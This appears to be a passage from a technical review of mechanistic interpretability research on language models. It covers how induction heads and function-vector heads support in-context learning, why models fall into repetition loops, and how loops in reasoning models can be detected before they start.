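Crosbie and Shutova had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared this with ablating random heads in the same layers. In one task, the model had to answer "Foo" if a string of four letters repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it did not. The table gives percentage accuracy after ten examples. Guessing would score about 50%.

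| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Ablate 1% of heads, random | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Ablate 1% of heads, induction | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Block only the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| Ablate 3% of heads, random | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Ablate 3% of heads, induction | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Block only the induction pattern in those heads | 58.7 | 61.2 |

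The fourth and last rows show attention knockouts, which stop tokens from attending to whatever followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama, the knockouts caused most of the damage that full ablation did, which suggests that the heads contribute mainly by attending in this way. Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. When Llama had to tell subjective from objective sentences, ablating 1% of its heads cut its gain from examples by 63.8% if those heads were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random.

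In InternLM2, blocking the pattern in 3% of heads did more damage than removing those heads. The blocked attention moves to other tokens, and a head that copies from the wrong place can do more damage than a missing head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids this side effect in its ablations by leaving the softmax unchanged and setting the head's output to zero.

Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads, so some of the effect they found may come from those heads. The knockout doesn't rule this out, because it blocked attention to the labels in earlier examples, and a function-vector head would probably need that same information to summarise the task.

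Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) give another reason for caution in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They ran similar letter tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating one induction head hardly mattered, but ablating three or more cut the model's recall of strings that contained a pattern by about 75%. Some of the damaged model's output was broken text, so a wrong answer at that point may show only that the model no longer works properly. Qwen2.5-7B degraded more smoothly.

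Still, the choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests with "Foo" and "Bar", the correct label is always somewhere in the prompt, so finding a similar example and copying its label is a good strategy. Many standard few-shot tasks require a word that is not in the prompt, so a copying head helps little.

### Training a model that hardly copies

Ablation shows what a finished model depends on, but not whether it needed induction heads to develop its other abilities. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, Hapax, they ignored the prediction error wherever copying an earlier pair would have given the right token, so little in its training favored learning induction.

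Hapax was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing a repeated random sequence. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the sudden change early in training disappeared. A control model that ignored the same number of positions at random showed almost no such effect. After 5,000 steps, the control model scored 93.5% on the copying test, the ordinary model 93.7% and Hapax 13.3%.

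On 34 few-shot tasks that require new answers, however, Hapax averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When those cases were excluded, Hapax did better, at 22.1% to 15.1%. Part of the ordinary model's success had come from copying, which appears to have hurt it when the answer was not among the examples.

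Function-vector heads can apparently develop without a strong set of induction heads, since they formed in Hapax and mattered for its few-shot accuracy. Induction might still help them develop, as Yin and Steinhardt suggested after studying the Pythia models. They saw induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which then declined, and no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

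The experiment is limited because Hapax kept some ability to copy and both models did poorly on many of the tasks. Induction may matter more in stronger models, though a larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Hapax was much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 3.76 after 5,000 steps compared with 2.67 for the other model, because so much ordinary text can be copied.

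When Şahin and colleagues measured the loss difference only at positions where copying could not help, the two models were statistically indistinguishable, and the ordinary one showed no sudden jump. The jump that Olsson's group observed therefore came mostly from models learning to copy.

### How much induction heads carry in current models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained three models in the three-billion-parameter class on the same 100 billion tokens. One had the standard design, another grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice in each pass.

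All three models showed the pattern Yin and Steinhardt found. Ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss difference. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the standard one did, for both abilities. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. How much a model depends on induction can therefore vary with how it is built, even when the training data are identical.

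The harm from removing heads also depends on position in the text. When Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens. In the grown and looped models, losing induction heads eventually did more harm than losing function-vector heads. A long text contains more to copy, so a test on short prompts may understate what induction heads do.

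The evidence suggests that induction heads do most of the literal copying in current open models and account for much of the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. They also help in few-shot tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. Function-vector heads matter more for tasks that need a new answer, and the separate contribution of induction heads to those tasks looks small in standard models above a billion parameters. The largest model in these ablations has 20 billion parameters, and it is unknown how far the same division holds in the leading models. If a long series of examples leads a model to stop refusing, either kind of head could be responsible, and an induction score alone would not distinguish them.

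## Why generated text falls into loops

A language model in a loop writes the same passage again and again. This is nearly the reverse of repeated-word divergence, in which a model that should keep repeating a word stops. Induction heads, which continue any passage that has started to repeat, seem to help keep loops going, but they explain only part of the problem and may not be what starts a loop.

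### The most probable text is often repetitive

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues showed that loops depend heavily on how a model picks its tokens. Beam search, like greedy decoding, aims for probable text, but it keeps several candidates and looks for the most probable one overall. Even with good models, maximising probability produced text that was bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Sampling from the whole vocabulary has a different problem, because it can pick bad tokens from the many that have tiny probabilities.

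Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. The model draws each token only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, the model draws from the first three.

Top-p sampling can break a loop only while the token that continues the loop has a probability below p. Once the probability exceeds p, that token is the only candidate left, and top-p sampling becomes greedy decoding.

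Small models without chat training very often fall into loops under greedy decoding. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and had them generate up to 300 tokens. The 70-million-parameter model fell into a loop 98.9% of the time, the 1.4-billion model 82.5% and the 6.9-billion model 83.1%.

### Each repeat makes the next one more likely

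Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how loops strengthen. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability it gave to each token of the next copy. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further copies, the average probability kept rising and then levelled off. Xu's group call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that already had a high probability, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences.

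A small rise in the probability of each repeated token makes a loop much harder to leave. Suppose a model samples its tokens and is repeating a ten-token sentence. If each token has a 90% chance of continuing the loop, the model completes another copy 35% of the time. At 99% per token, this rises to 90%, and at 99.9%, to 99%.

The softmax formula suggests why the probability rises and then levels off. Suppose a head looks for earlier places where the text matched, and scores each match 3 points above everything else. If a ten-token sentence has occurred once in a context of 200 tokens, the single match gets 9% of the attention. After ten copies, the ten matches together get 42%, and the repeated passage dilutes the attention to the rest of the context. Each new copy also adds nine tokens that don't match, so the matches' combined share can never exceed 69%.

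Self-reinforcement also fits the behaviour of ChatGPT's sibling model, which broke down on repeated single-token words but kept repeating longer ones. A looping sentence contains many different tokens, so it should not produce the false attention sinks that a long run of one token does, and the sink mechanism would not end the loop.

### Do induction heads take over the output?

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, proposed that induction heads come to dominate the output during repetition and shut out the other heads. They define the toxicity τ as a share:

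τ = influence of the induction heads / influence of all heads

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, τ rose sharply when the model was repeating and stayed fairly low on ordinary tasks. When τ was at least 0.65, the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) fell nearly six times as fast as when τ was below 0.5. This evidence is correlational. Induction heads become active whenever text repeats, so their share would rise in a loop even if something else had caused the loop.

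Their repair divides the output of every induction head by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far. If the other heads stay the same, the share becomes

new τ = τ / ((1 − τ) × log(t + 2) + τ)

A share of 0.65 would fall to 0.23 by token 500. The paper proves that the repair does not increase τ, but that follows just from shrinking the heads' output and doesn't show that loops become rarer. The divisor also depends only on position, so by token 500 the heads have about a sixth of their normal output whether or not the text is repeating. A model copying a name from a long document would lose their help too.

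The experiments are inconclusive. Wang's group tested whether the model stopped after repeating a word a requested number of times, not whether it fell into loops while writing ordinary text. They write that the repaired model accurately followed requests for up to 512 repetitions. But one of their tables lists only 118.9 repetitions for a request of 512, which would mean the model stopped far too early. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, saying it needed to be refined.

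Better evidence comes from Doan and colleagues, who took 100 looping texts and switched off attention heads where the repetition began. Switching off the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores sharply reduced the repetition. But switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat, and switching off a larger share of the induction heads brought some of it back.

A small independent experiment on GPT-2 had the opposite result. Ablating the six strongest induction heads in the 124-million-parameter version increased local repetition, a measure of how often tokens recur within short windows of text, by 0.31. Ablating other heads lowered it by 0.02. Given "The capital of India is", the intact model's first choice was "home", while the ablated model's was "India". Repetition was highest with about four heads ablated and declined as more were ablated. The increase was smaller in the 355-million-parameter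 version. Restoring the original activations removed 97% of the increase, but this adds little evidence because the ablation was the only change to the model.

The two results may be compatible. Doan and colleagues removed heads after a loop had started, while the GPT-2 experiment removed them from the beginning, on ordinary prompts. Induction heads could sustain an existing loop and also help a model avoid starting one, perhaps because a model that uses its context poorly repeats recent words instead. But the two experiments also used different models and measures, and a word that recurs within 20 tokens is not necessarily part of a loop.

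### Two kinds of loop

Mahaut and Franzon provide more direct evidence that starting a loop and continuing one are different processes. They collected loops that arose after ordinary text. Then they replaced that text with two copies of the repeated passage, so that the prompt established a pattern to continue. The original text and the new prompt led to the same repeated output, so any internal differences had to come from the context rather than the words the model was writing.

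To see what each head contributed, they trained a linear map that translates the head's output into a prediction. They then compared the token that would continue the loop with the most likely token that would break it. The table gives the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| | Loop after ordinary text | Loop provoked by repeated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | High from the first cycle | Low at first, then rises steeply |
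| Attention heads | Most favour the loop a little, and none clearly opposes it | A few favour it strongly, most are neutral, and some increasingly oppose it |
| Top-p sampling, with several copies already in the prompt | The repeated text often changes | The model repeats nearly the same text, even when p is high |

Two attention heads favoured repetition in both kinds of loop. In the loops after ordinary text, they became strongly active only at the second cycle, when the context already contained two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that these loops begin for other reasons and then produce the repeated text that copying depends on. The two kinds of loop became more alike in later cycles, though.

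The experiment's design explains part of the difference in confidence. Greedy decoding produced the natural loops in the dataset, so each of their tokens was already the model's most probable choice in its context. In the other condition, the first copy of the passage had no preceding context that made it likely, so the steep rise in confidence after that copy is more informative than the low starting point.

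The evidence about heads is correlational, because Mahaut and Franzon read the heads' outputs but did not ablate any. The contrast was also clearer in some models than in others. The smallest model relied on the same two heads in both conditions, and they ran the largest at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected its results. They also describe the effect of sampling on natural loops inconsistently, saying in one place that it changed the amount of repetition little and in another that it reduced it.

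Still, if the distinction holds, a fix that works on one kind of loop may fail on the other. More random sampling can break a natural loop, but it does little once a prompt full of repeated examples has established a pattern. Ablating a few heads might work better on loops driven by examples, where a few heads cause most of the repetition, than on natural loops, where many heads contribute at once.

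### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for the push to continue in the feed-forward blocks instead. They generated 1,000 looping texts with each of four models, which had between 1.8 and 3 billion parameters. A text counted as looping if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They then scored every neuron:

score = average activity in the 30 tokens after the loop begins − average activity in the 30 tokens before

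Here, a loop begins where the second copy of the repeated text starts. Only a few neurons had high scores. In Gemma-2B, the activity of the highest-scoring ones kept growing as the loop continued. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle of the network.

The high-scoring neurons are active during loops but may not cause them, so Hiraoka and Inui switched them off once repetition began in 100 new texts from each model. This prevented up to 25% of the loops, or up to 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. In one text, Gemma-2B listed parts of a house as questions and then kept repeating "The driveway?" With 600 repetition neurons off, it wrote the phrase once and moved on to an ordinary paragraph about what people love about their homes.

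They also ran the test in the other direction, adding 1 to each neuron's activity partway through texts that had not looped. This caused more loops than the same change to random neurons. The random changes also caused many loops, so disturbing a network may itself make repetition more likely. In a typical example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to encourage copying from the context, rather than just repeating whatever the model wrote last.

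Ablation prevented about a third of loops at best, so most loops must have other causes, or other components must compensate after ablation. Induction heads might be among these causes or components, but they only partly share layers with repetition neurons. In Gemma-2B, both were common in some of the same layers, though the heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and the neurons in layer 18. In Pythia and Llama, the locations of the heads and neurons did not align strongly. Location is weak evidence either way, since a head can influence a neuron many layers later through the residual stream.

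Doan and colleagues tested the relationship between the induction heads and the neurons by ablating them in Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks that require the model to recognise patterns in strings of letters or pairs of words. Removing either group alone reduced recall by roughly 40 to 80%. Removing both reduced it by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. They conclude that induction heads detect the repetition and then activate the neurons, which carry it out.

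The result fits a different explanation at least as well. If the heads acted only through the neurons, ablating all the relevant heads would leave the neurons with no role, and removing the neurons too would have little further effect. The extra damage suggests that the neurons also get information from elsewhere, or that the 3% of heads Doan's group removed did not include all the relevant ones. Measuring the neurons' activity after ablating the heads would help decide between these two possibilities.

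*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar control over repetition through features, which are internal patterns that can involve many neurons. Activating repetition features increased repetition more in GPT-2 small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. Switching the features off reduced repetition about as well as the best alternative methods, but mainly on questions that already tended to produce repetitive answers.

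### Repetition in the training data

These components learned their behaviour in training, so the loops may originate in the training text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between the amount of repetition in training data and in generated text. They trained GPT-2 models on portions of five datasets, sorted by how repetitive the text was. When they randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training, so that the models had less opportunity to learn from them, the models fell into repetition much less.

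This is stronger evidence about where repetition comes from than any ablation of a finished model. Li's group also used it to reinterpret earlier remedies. In 2021, Zihao Fu and colleagues had attributed repetition to words that many other words tend to lead to, and reduced it by merging such word pairs into single units. Li's group found that merging only the pairs that were repetitive in the training text worked as well as merging all of them, while merging the same number of random pairs from Fu's list did not. They also report that penalising repetition in the data remained important in larger models and after instruction tuning.

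This is compatible with Xu's finding that a model looped even though only 0.02% of the text in its Wikipedia training dataset consisted of consecutive repeated sentences. Names and phrases recur constantly in ordinary writing. A model can learn from them that copying improves its predictions, and then copy whole sentences too, although people rarely repeat those.

The data explanation is therefore compatible with the explanations based on heads and neurons. Aoyama and colleagues showed that repeated pairs in the training text also cause induction heads to form, so blocking attention to repeated words probably weakens the copying circuit too. Li's experiment shows that changing the training prevents loops, but not which internal component the change affected.

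Repetition within a text is also different from repeated copies of a document in a training set. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeated training data damages induction heads disproportionately. Removing duplicate documents does not remove the names and phrases that recur within each document, so it would not obviously prevent loops.

Vera Zúñiga's September 2026 comparison of 17 models, *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, suggests that training data and model size alone do not determine how often a model falls into loops. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens. At every step, it saw only the last two tokens and chose the most probable next one. With Pythia-160M, 43% of starts ended in a single token repeating forever. With GPT-Neo-125M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text collection, only 5% did. Each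 model family behaved consistently across a more than tenfold range of sizes.

The test provides very little evidence about ordinary loops. With two tokens of context, a model has almost nothing to copy, and in four of six models the effect vanished once the context reached 16 tokens. The comparison is also observational, and the two families differ in more than their architecture, so Vera Zúñiga does not claim that it refutes Li's training experiment.

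### What the repairs cost

The copying that sustains a loop also helps a model use its prompt, so a fix for loops can easily do more harm than the loops themselves. Doan and colleagues measured this trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B by switching off either 250 repetition neurons in the first, middle or last fifth of the network, or the top 3% of induction heads. The second column gives the change in recall, after ten examples, for inputs that contain a pattern. The last column gives the change in BLEU, a translation score out of 100, over three language pairs with either no examples or five.

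| Switched off | Pattern recall (percentage points) | Loops | Translation (BLEU points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the first fifth | −1.7 to +0.5 | Hardly any change | – |
| Neurons in the middle fifth | −7.0 to −1.5 | Fewer | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| Neurons in the last fifth | −68.0 to −38.0 | Up to 40% fewer | −12.0 to −3.6 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | −77.1 to −53.1 | Far fewer | – |

Of the useful targets, the middle neurons can be switched off with the least harm to performance. On a standard sentiment test with five examples, the model scored 0.889 intact, 0.896 with the middle neurons switched off, and 0.857 with the last group switched off. Doan and colleagues write that the middle-layer repair reduced repetition in translations. Their diversity measure doesn't support this, since the share of distinct word pairs fell by 0.003 to 0.005. Translations may loop too rarely for this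 measure to show a benefit.

Hiraoka and Inui used perplexity on Wikipedia text to measure how much switching off repetition neurons harmed the models. Perplexity rose moderately in the three English models and substantially in the Japanese one. Even a moderate rise can accompany a serious loss of ability, because most Wikipedia text does not require a model to learn a task from examples, which is the ability that suffered most in Doan's tests.

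The same problem affects the evidence for down-weighting induction heads. Wang's group report that perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25, but they measured it on text the model generated, and looping text is highly predictable. They ran no standard test of in-context learning and acknowledge that their method could weaken it.

Other repairs penalise repetition directly. The crudest stops a model from writing any phrase of a certain length twice, which also blocks names and set expressions that ought to recur. Xu's group instead fine-tuned their model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence many times, with this loss for each token after the first copy:

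loss = −log(1 − |P(token in this copy) − λ × P(same token in the previous copy)|)

The loss is smallest when a token's probability in each copy is λ times its probability in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 should fall to 0.4 in the next copy and 0.2 in the one after, so the training reverses self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues mixed these updates equally with ordinary training, which is supposed to preserve useful repetition. They report far fewer loops, no worse perplexity and better text in both open-ended writing and news summaries. Neither task tests whether the model still learns from repeated examples in a prompt.

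Hapax, a model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little incentive to copy, gives some idea of the possible drawbacks of repairing the training data. It did 66% worse than the ordinary model at repeating text verbatim. But the two models differed significantly on 21 few-shot tasks that needed new answers, and Hapax did better on 13 of them. Li's group used a different method, so its drawbacks may differ. The weights of Hapax are public, so researchers could compare how often it and the ordinary model loop, to find out whether a model that hardly copies still gets stuck.

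In a model already in use, these side effects might be limited to text that has started to repeat. Doan's group measured the loss of in-context learning with the middle-layer neurons off throughout each task, but in the looping texts the group switched the neurons off only after the repetition had started. Ordinary software can detect an exact repeat by comparing strings, so a system could switch the neurons off when it finds one and back on when the repetition has stopped.

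## Why reasoning models get stuck, and how early it can be seen

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) points out that loops had become less severe as models grew and chat training improved, then returned with reasoning models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that the loops it studied arose mainly while the model was thinking. A loop often runs until the model reaches its token limit, so the user pays for the whole chain and gets no answer. Most developers recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid loops.

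Induction heads and repetition neurons may help keep a loop going, but they need some repetition to start from. The work on reasoning models suggests where that first repetition comes from.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis's group tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. With a looser threshold of ten occurrences of a 10-token string, the looping rate of Alibaba's QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they read by hand were false positives, such as a formula the model had reused.

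Several of the models were distilled, meaning that a smaller student was trained on chains of thought written by a larger teacher. With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Among students of DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Harder problems usually produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

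A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning. To check this, they cut off one of the student's chains just before its final loop and had each model continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's contained a key insight into the problem, compared with one of the student's. Both models started from the same text, so the difference must come from what they had learned.

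This was a single chain, however, and in another the teacher also looped in all five continuations. The text it received already contained several rounds of the student's repeated mistakes, and Pipis's group suggests that such a confused history can make a better model loop too.

Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, unlike most, looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, often because they reached the answer and then kept generating statements that they would now write it in plain text.

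### When going back is easier than going on

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning could cause loops. In the first, the next useful step is hard to learn and a backward step, such as restating the problem, is easy.

Suppose the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and a backward step with probability 0.3. The right step differs from problem to problem, and the student cannot tell which of n possible steps is the right one here. If it gives the backward step probability q₀ and the possible steps q₁ to qₙ, its average training loss is

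loss = −0.3 log q₀ − 0.7 × (average of log q₁, …, log qₙ)

The loss is lowest when the model gives the backward step a probability of q₀ = 0.3 and each of the n other steps 0.7/n. With five other steps, the right one gets only 0.14, so greedy decoding picks the backward step. Three indistinguishable steps are enough for this to happen, since each gets about 0.23. The model then returns to the same decision, and if its probabilities haven't changed, it goes back again.

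The student has made no mistake about the backward step, which has exactly the teacher's probability. It goes wrong because it splits the rest.

Temperature changes how often the model takes each step, but not their order. In the example with five possible steps, the probabilities become:

| Temperature | Backward step | Right step | Four wrong steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
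| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 62% |

Raising the temperature gets the model out of the loop, but mostly onto wrong paths. At any temperature, the model has at most a one-in-six chance of taking the right step, whereas the teacher would take it every time under greedy decoding.

To see whether real transformers behave like this, the group trained small ones (about 85 million parameters) to solve a simple maze. Five paths led away from a junction, and only one reached the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model kept moving between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, fewer than the 20% expected from picking a path at random. Higher temperatures reduced the looping, but accuracy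 rose only to about chance. On mazes with shorter paths, where the right choice is easier to learn, the loops essentially disappeared.

In a second version, the training examples sometimes explored a wrong path and came back. At a temperature of 1, this model solved 72% of the mazes, but it took 67 steps on average, where a perfect learner would take 25. Similarly, among the open reasoning models, the students seldom looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer chains than their teacher.

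### Returning to the same mistake

The other mechanism needs only small errors. The training examples here showed random choices among the five paths, with a return to the start and another random choice after each dead end, so a perfect learner would give every path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but it gave some paths slightly higher probabilities, mostly the same ones each time it returned to the start. Greedy decoding turned these small differences into a loop. The model took its most-visited path 11.8 times on average and solved 44% of the mazes.

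Some of the model's preference must come from what it had learned, rather than from copying its earlier choice the way an induction head would. Its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so it was never in the text to be copied.

In this case, sampling raised accuracy to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the model's routes were as short as a perfect learner's. Changing the training examples to make already-tried paths slightly less likely, by 0.1 each, eliminated the loops and let the model solve every maze, even under greedy decoding.

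Repetition can then strengthen itself, as it does in ordinary text. In the maze with the hard junction, including one pure loop in every thousand training examples was enough to push the probability of another backward step towards 1 as a loop continued.

The maze experiments show that both mechanisms can cause loops, but they don't show how many of the loops in real reasoning models come from these mechanisms. A step in a real chain of thought is a sentence or more, so nobody can list all the alternatives and add up their probabilities. The mechanisms also describe what the model has learned without identifying which attention heads or neurons implement it.

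### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen because they tend to cause loops. Three of its seven tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning and logical paradoxes.

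In the benchmark, loops of digits were common in every kind of model, but loops of sentences occurred mainly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, sentence loops affected 45% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, but under 1% from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. This agrees with the first mechanism of Pipis and colleagues, which needs an easy backward step, because chains of thought often restate and start over, unlike ordinary chat replies.

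The same student looped on 62% of the problems when both kinds of loop were counted. Among the closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped least, at 4.7% and 5.3%, both in thinking mode. Both are 2025 models and ran with their providers' default settings, so the comparison with the open models is rough.

The count of digit loops may also include correct answers. The benchmark counts any repeating run of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, but one sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros.

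### Whether size matters

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, but their results appear to conflict less with that finding when the two kinds of loop are considered separately. These are the rates on LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Loops of sentences | Loops of digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
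| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

Within each family, loops of sentences become rarer as the models get larger. In Qwen3, however, loops of digits become more common and cancel the improvement. If some of these digit loops are correct strings of zeros, a better model might produce more of them. Pipis's results mostly concern loops of sentences, which decline with size, because the contest problems rarely require hundreds of digits.

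The choice of models matters too, because Duan's group compared across families, where differences in training can easily outweigh differences in size. An 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on only 15% of the problems, less than any model in the table. The group's reasoning models also started at 7 billion parameters, while the steepest drop in Pipis's results came between 1.5 and 7 billion. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a similar drop over that range. In failed attempts at AIME problems under greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion student returned 83% of the time to a line of reasoning it had already rejected, and the 7-billion student did so 52% of the time.

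Larger models within a family therefore probably get stuck repeating sentences less often, but size is a poor guide to which of two unrelated models will loop more.

### What changes inside the model

Duan and colleagues studied two open models as loops formed. When the repetition began, the entropy of the next-token predictions fell almost to zero. After several rounds of a loop, the internal vectors of the same word in successive rounds had a cosine similarity close to 1, which they describe as a collapse of the model's internal state.

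Some of this collapse is to be expected, because a transformer computes similar vectors for identical stretches of text when the text before them is also similar, whatever started the loop.

A more informative change occurs *before* the exact repetition. The group averaged the last-layer vectors of each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. In the loops they examined, the chain began to cycle through the same few clusters while its sentences still differed in wording. At this stage, the model was already writing phrases such as "Wait, let me think differently".

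During the loops, attention was concentrated on the attention sinks and the last 128 tokens. As repeats filled the recent text, they drew more of the attention. Duan's group conclude that this keeps the loop going. But the same pattern occurs on ordinary inputs, so it cannot by itself explain why a loop starts. The evidence is also correlational, because the group did not block any of this attention.

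Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, did intervene on attention, in five reasoning models given inputs designed to make them overthink or loop. When a classifier indicated trouble, they moved the balance of attention between the prompt and the generated text back towards normal, and reduced attention to words that were receiving unusually much. The average loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, and accuracy on ordinary problems did not fall overall. So attention does seem to help sustain some loops. But nearly three-quarters of the looping remained, and because the method makes both changes at once, it is unclear which one helped. *LoopGuard* (2026) also intervenes to break loops, but on the stored keys and values of earlier tokens.

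### Recognising a loop

Duan's group trained simple classifiers to tell a looping model from a normal one by its hidden states. Even linear classifiers were more than 99% accurate for both kinds of loop. But comparing strings already finds exact repeats, so a classifier is useful only if it gives a warning before the text repeats.

The group therefore used the linear classifier as the input to an alarm for loops of sentences. For each sentence i, it takes the average last-layer vector hᵢ and computes a score:

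xᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

A positive score means that the sentence looks more like part of a loop than like normal reasoning. Single scores are noisy, so the alarm adds them up with a standard method called the cumulative sum:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score on chains that did not loop. Scores above r raise the sum and scores below r lower it. The sum never drops below zero, so a long stretch of normal reasoning cannot push it low enough to hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when the sum has stayed above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

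In this invented example, r is −1, the threshold is 5, and the sum must exceed it for three sentences.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Sum S | Sentences in a row above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 3 (alarm) |

The high score at sentence 2 fades away, while the run of moderately high scores from sentence 5 sets off the alarm.

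Across eight reasoning models, the alarm went off before the repetition began in 64–76% of looping chains, on average 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead. It also went off in 24–34% of chains that never looped. Without the rule about consecutive sentences, it caught 72–86% of loops, but the false alarm rate rose to 40–62%.

These false alarm rates are surprisingly high. The group set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the largest sum seen in a calibration set of 50 normal chains for each model. If the normal test chains were similar to the calibration chains, each should exceed the largest calibration sum only about once in 51 times, and the higher threshold no more often than that. Either the test and calibration chains differed, or the tuning left the threshold lower than the description implies.

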